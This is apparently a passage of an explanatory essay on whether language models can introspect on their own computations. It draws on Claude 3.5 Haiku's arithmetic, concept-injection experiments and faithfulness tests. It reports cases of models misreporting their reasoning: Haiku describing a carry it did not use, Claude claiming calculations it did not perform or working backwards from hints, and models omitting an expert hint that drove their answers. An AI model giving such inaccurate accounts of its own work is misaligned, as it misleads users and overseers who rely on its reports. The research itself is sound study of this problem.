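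Other work suggests that some models' internal states contain information about carries. In *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), simple classifiers trained on a model's internal states could tell with almost 100% accuracy by layer 19 whether a three-digit addition involved a carry. But by the same layer, classifiers could also read off the sum. The carry may therefore have been detectable because it follows from the numbers and their sum, not because the model used it to compute the sum. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that when a model adds several numbers, its internal states cluster by the digit it is about to write, and each cluster divides further by the incoming carry.

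A small model can learn to carry explicitly if its training encourages it. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small model that developed a clear internal representation of the carry when trained on multiplication. According to the paper, this doesn't conflict with the results from large models, because their training data never forced them to carry systematically.

How a model divides numbers into tokens also affects what it learns. Llama 3 8B can write a three-digit answer as one token, so it must compute all the digits in one forward pass. Gemma 2 9B writes one digit at a time and can compute later digits in later passes. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that models trained from scratch to write long sums over several tokens developed circular representations of numbers. When the whole answer fitted into one token, several strategies worked, and whether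 circular representations appeared depended on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts weights during training. So some of the differences between Haiku and the open models may be real differences in how they add.

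## What the model says about how it adds

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36+59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked it to explain briefly how it got there, Haiku replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens (3+5+1) to get 9. This is the method taught in school, but it doesn't appear in the attribution graph for this sum.

The team traced the answer 95 in the conversation and found the same input, "add", lookup-table and "sum" features as on the bare prompt "calc: 36+59=". If Haiku had added differently in the conversation, its explanation could have been true. The follow-up question can't have affected the computation, because it came after Haiku had answered.

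The team describes no graph for the explanation itself. There is good evidence of how Haiku arrived at 95, but nobody has shown what happened inside it as it wrote that it had carried the 1. It may have used the school method while writing the explanation, since it can easily add 6+9 and 3+5+1. The explanation would still be a false account of how it had found 95 earlier.

### Learning to add and learning to explain

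Lindsey and colleagues think Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add because training adjusted its weights to make correct answers more likely. That process can produce methods nobody ever wrote down. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives a similar explanation and says that Claude "seems to be unaware" of its own strategies for mental arithmetic.

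This account is plausible because written explanations of addition usually mention carrying, and few are likely to describe a model that estimates 92 while looking up a final digit of 5. Learning to imitate such text also doesn't specifically train a model to match its explanation to its own computation. But the team didn't test this account, and it remains a reasonable guess without a trace of how the model produced its explanation.

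Comșa and Shanahan (2025) describe a similar case in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* They asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. Gemini listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. They consider this mimicry of how people describe their own writing. They define a self-report as introspective only if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped cause the report. Haiku's explanation is inaccurate, so it does not meet this definition. It is also much more believable than Gemini's claim about reading aloud, and researchers needed an attribution graph to show that it was wrong.

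### How much one exchange can show

The method Haiku described is valid arithmetic, and part of it resembles the graph, since Haiku does look up what 6 and 9 produce in the last digit. The graph contradicts the carry and the separate addition of the tens, because it shows the tens digit coming from an estimate of the whole sum. The graph captures only part of the model, so we can't rule out a carry somewhere else. Even if there is one, Haiku's explanation left out the estimate.

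The question was also ambiguous, because "How did you get that?" can be a request for a justification. A shopkeeper who hears it from a customer will probably add up the bill again aloud, however they did it in their head the first time. If Haiku took the question this way, it gave a good answer. But "I added" is a statement about what it did, and it would misinform anyone who wanted to know that. The team doesn't report asking specifically about internal processing, which could have separated the two readings.

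One exchange about one sum shows that Haiku can misdescribe its arithmetic, but not how often it does so.

Asking for a one-word answer matters too, because it made Haiku find the sum without writing anything down. When a model works through a problem in writing, each step becomes input for later forward passes, so the text can be part of the computation. Gurnee and colleagues found evidence of this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. At each position, they removed the ten most active J-lens directions, except those for words the model was about to say. This hurt performance on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. They suggest that writing the steps down saves the model from holding them internally.

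The steps Claude writes out can still misdescribe how it reached an answer. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, and features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64, were active as expected. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead there.

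### Can models ever report their own states?

Lindsey has since worked on this question more directly. In a podcast interview, *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey* (2026), Lindsey described leading Anthropic's "model psych team", which studies models' capacity for introspection, among other topics.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria for a self-report to show introspective awareness. The report must be accurate, and Lindsey gives models' descriptions of how they calculate as an example of failing this criterion. It must also be grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have led to a different report. The influence must be internal, so the model can't infer its state from what it has already written. The model must also represent the fact that it is in this state before it says so. For example, a disturbance that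 makes a model more likely to say "love" might lead it to complete the sentence "I am thinking about" with that word without having noticed anything beforehand. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments offer only indirect evidence on this last criterion.

The third criterion is stricter than Comșa and Shanahan's definition. They ran Gemini 1.0 Pro at a low temperature, which makes its output less random, and asked it whether the temperature was high or low. It correctly answered that the temperature was relatively low, saying that its recent responses had been consistent. They count this as a minimal case of introspection, but it doesn't meet Lindsey's criteria because anyone reading the same responses could have drawn the same conclusion.

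To test for introspection, Lindsey injected known concepts into a model. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded the model's internal state when it was asked to talk about the word, then subtracted the average state for other words. Adding the difference to the model's activity injects the concept. In the prompt, Lindsey explained that researchers could inject thoughts and asked whether the model detected one. A response counted as a success only if it reported an injected thought before mentioning the word and correctly identified the concept.

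Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest success rate, about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the released models claimed to detect anything in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions, so they weren't just making it agreeable. Claude 3.5 Haiku was tested too, but only Opus 4 and 4.1 stood out among the released models.

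Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the addition case, because he asked a model about an answer it had already given. He forced Opus 4.1 to respond to a sentence with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally it called the word an accident. When Lindsey injected the concept of bread before the forced response, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended. Injecting it afterwards did not have this effect. The model therefore seems to draw on its earlier internal state when it reports whether it meant to say something.

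When the model accepted the word, however, it also made up a reason why bread had come to mind. A model can apparently have some access to what it intended and still invent the explanation for it, and an explanation is what people are requesting when they ask "How did you get that?"

### Information a model uses but doesn't report

The 2026 work by Gurnee and colleagues suggests why a model might be unable to describe something it does well. They argue that models report from a small set of internal states, which the J-lens approximately identifies. In one test, they asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They then swapped either the small part of the concept that a few J-lens words could describe, or the much larger remainder, for that of another concept. The new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they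 swapped the small part and 5% when they swapped the remainder.

The researchers then looked for tasks that use the same information without going through these states. They gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the J-lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while it read the question. The model then said French when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and could still detect a French sentence inserted in the text. The results were much the same across eight passages in various languages. The name of the language showed up in the J-lens about equally often in every task, but only some of the tasks depended on it.

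In a related experiment, the model read text with lines of roughly equal length. When it continued the text, it broke the line in about the right place, so it must have kept track of the length. Yet no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F (for "forty-six") to S (for "sixty-five"). Across eleven passages, the swap changed the answers to questions but not the line breaks.

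Haiku may add the way Sonnet 4.5 breaks lines. It would use its estimate of the sum and its lookup of the last digit without being able to report either, and then explain the answer from general knowledge of addition. This is an inference, since Gurnee and colleagues didn't study the 36+59 exchange and their experiments used newer models.

Their results for numbers are also mixed. They tested whether swapping one concept for another would change the answers to several questions about it, using countries, months, animals and number words. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best. Number words worked poorly, perhaps because models handle small numbers outside the reportable states, or perhaps only because the J-lens misses the form small numbers take in those states. But the intermediate results 21 and 42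 did appear in the J-lens during the longer calculation in Claude Opus 4.5, so arithmetic isn't always hidden. Even if Haiku could report that its estimate was 92, it might not be able to describe the method that used that estimate.

### When the input gives the answer away

A correct self-report wouldn't prove introspection either. If Haiku had carried the 1, it could have produced the same explanation from the question alone, without consulting its internal states.

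Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found this problem in earlier experiments. In one, Llama 3.1 8B was given sentences with labels derived from its own internal activity and had to predict the labels of new sentences. It did well. But on one type of label, simple classifiers did as well or better using only the model's initial representations of the words, before any layer had processed them, so the model may not have needed access to its own states. For another type, the researchers scrambled the training labels so that the direction the labels measured no longer had an obvious meaning. The model's accuracy then fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

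In another experiment, models had to predict how strongly they held a fact when the prompt contradicted it, for instance by placing Rome in a prompt about the capital of France. The models picked the correct category out of three 42–54% of the time. Classifiers given only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50–57%.

Singh and colleagues accept that input alone can't explain Lindsey's injection results, but they question what the models detected. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often reported injections in these trials too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third option, the models still couldn't reliably distinguish injection from prompt manipulation, so they may have detected only that something was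 odd.

This weakens the case for introspection but doesn't settle it for Claude, which the researchers couldn't test because outsiders can't alter its internal activity. Lindsey also required the model to name the right concept, which it couldn't do from a vague sense of oddness alone. But injecting a concept also makes a model more likely to mention it, so the two effects together might be enough. Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence is insufficient, not that models can't introspect.

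### Training models to explain themselves

If models explain themselves badly because they weren't trained to do it accurately, training should help. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They used standard interpretability experiments to find the correct answers, then trained a copy of the model to predict them.

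In one task, the researchers took a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced part of the model's internal state with the state from a sentence about Rome. The copy had to predict whether the output would change, and to what. It was exactly right 64.0% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the untrained model. In the other task, it had to predict how removing a hint from the prompt would change the answer to a multiple-choice question. Training raised its score from 8.9% to 83.4%. The untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen questions so that about half of the answers would change.

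They also trained a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, to explain Qwen. Llama scored 54.1% and 58.1% on the two tasks, so having the same internals as the model being explained seems to help. However, training changes the copy while the model it describes stays fixed, so the copy is not quite explaining itself.

These results fit the idea that doing a task and explaining it are separate skills, and they suggest the gap isn't permanent. But a prediction of an experiment's outcome is easier to grade than a description of a method of addition. To train Haiku to describe its method, researchers would need a reliable account of that method for many sums, and any mistakes in their attribution graphs would end up in Haiku's explanations.

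### What would count as evidence

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) examines how researchers could establish that an explanation draws on the computation behind an answer. In its experiments, models answered multiple-choice questions that included a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The three main models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often when the sentence was included. But the explanations attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases for three of the four models tested, and in 6.4% for the fourth.

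An explanation that leaves out the real cause may still come from a computation that used it, so researchers have to examine the model's internal state. Eftekharizadeh argues that the usual evidence can mislead them there too. In the strongest case, a direction in a model's internal state predicted the expert's choice very well, and altering the state along this direction affected the explanation step more than altering it along a comparable random direction. But a direction that the same procedure produced from scrambled labels had 61–76% of the effect, so most of the effect didn't depend on which option the expert had named.

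Eftekharizadeh proposes a control like this for every such result, which keeps the procedure the same but removes the information under test. Failing the control means only that the link is "not established", because the model might use the information by another route. One result in the fourth model passed, but the real and control changes differed in size, so the result is hard to interpret.

A comparable test for 36+59 would change the features Haiku uses for addition, such as the lookup-table feature for 6 and 9, while keeping 95 as the written answer. If this altered the explanation more than a control change of the same size did, that would be evidence that the explanation depends on those features, even though it describes them wrongly.
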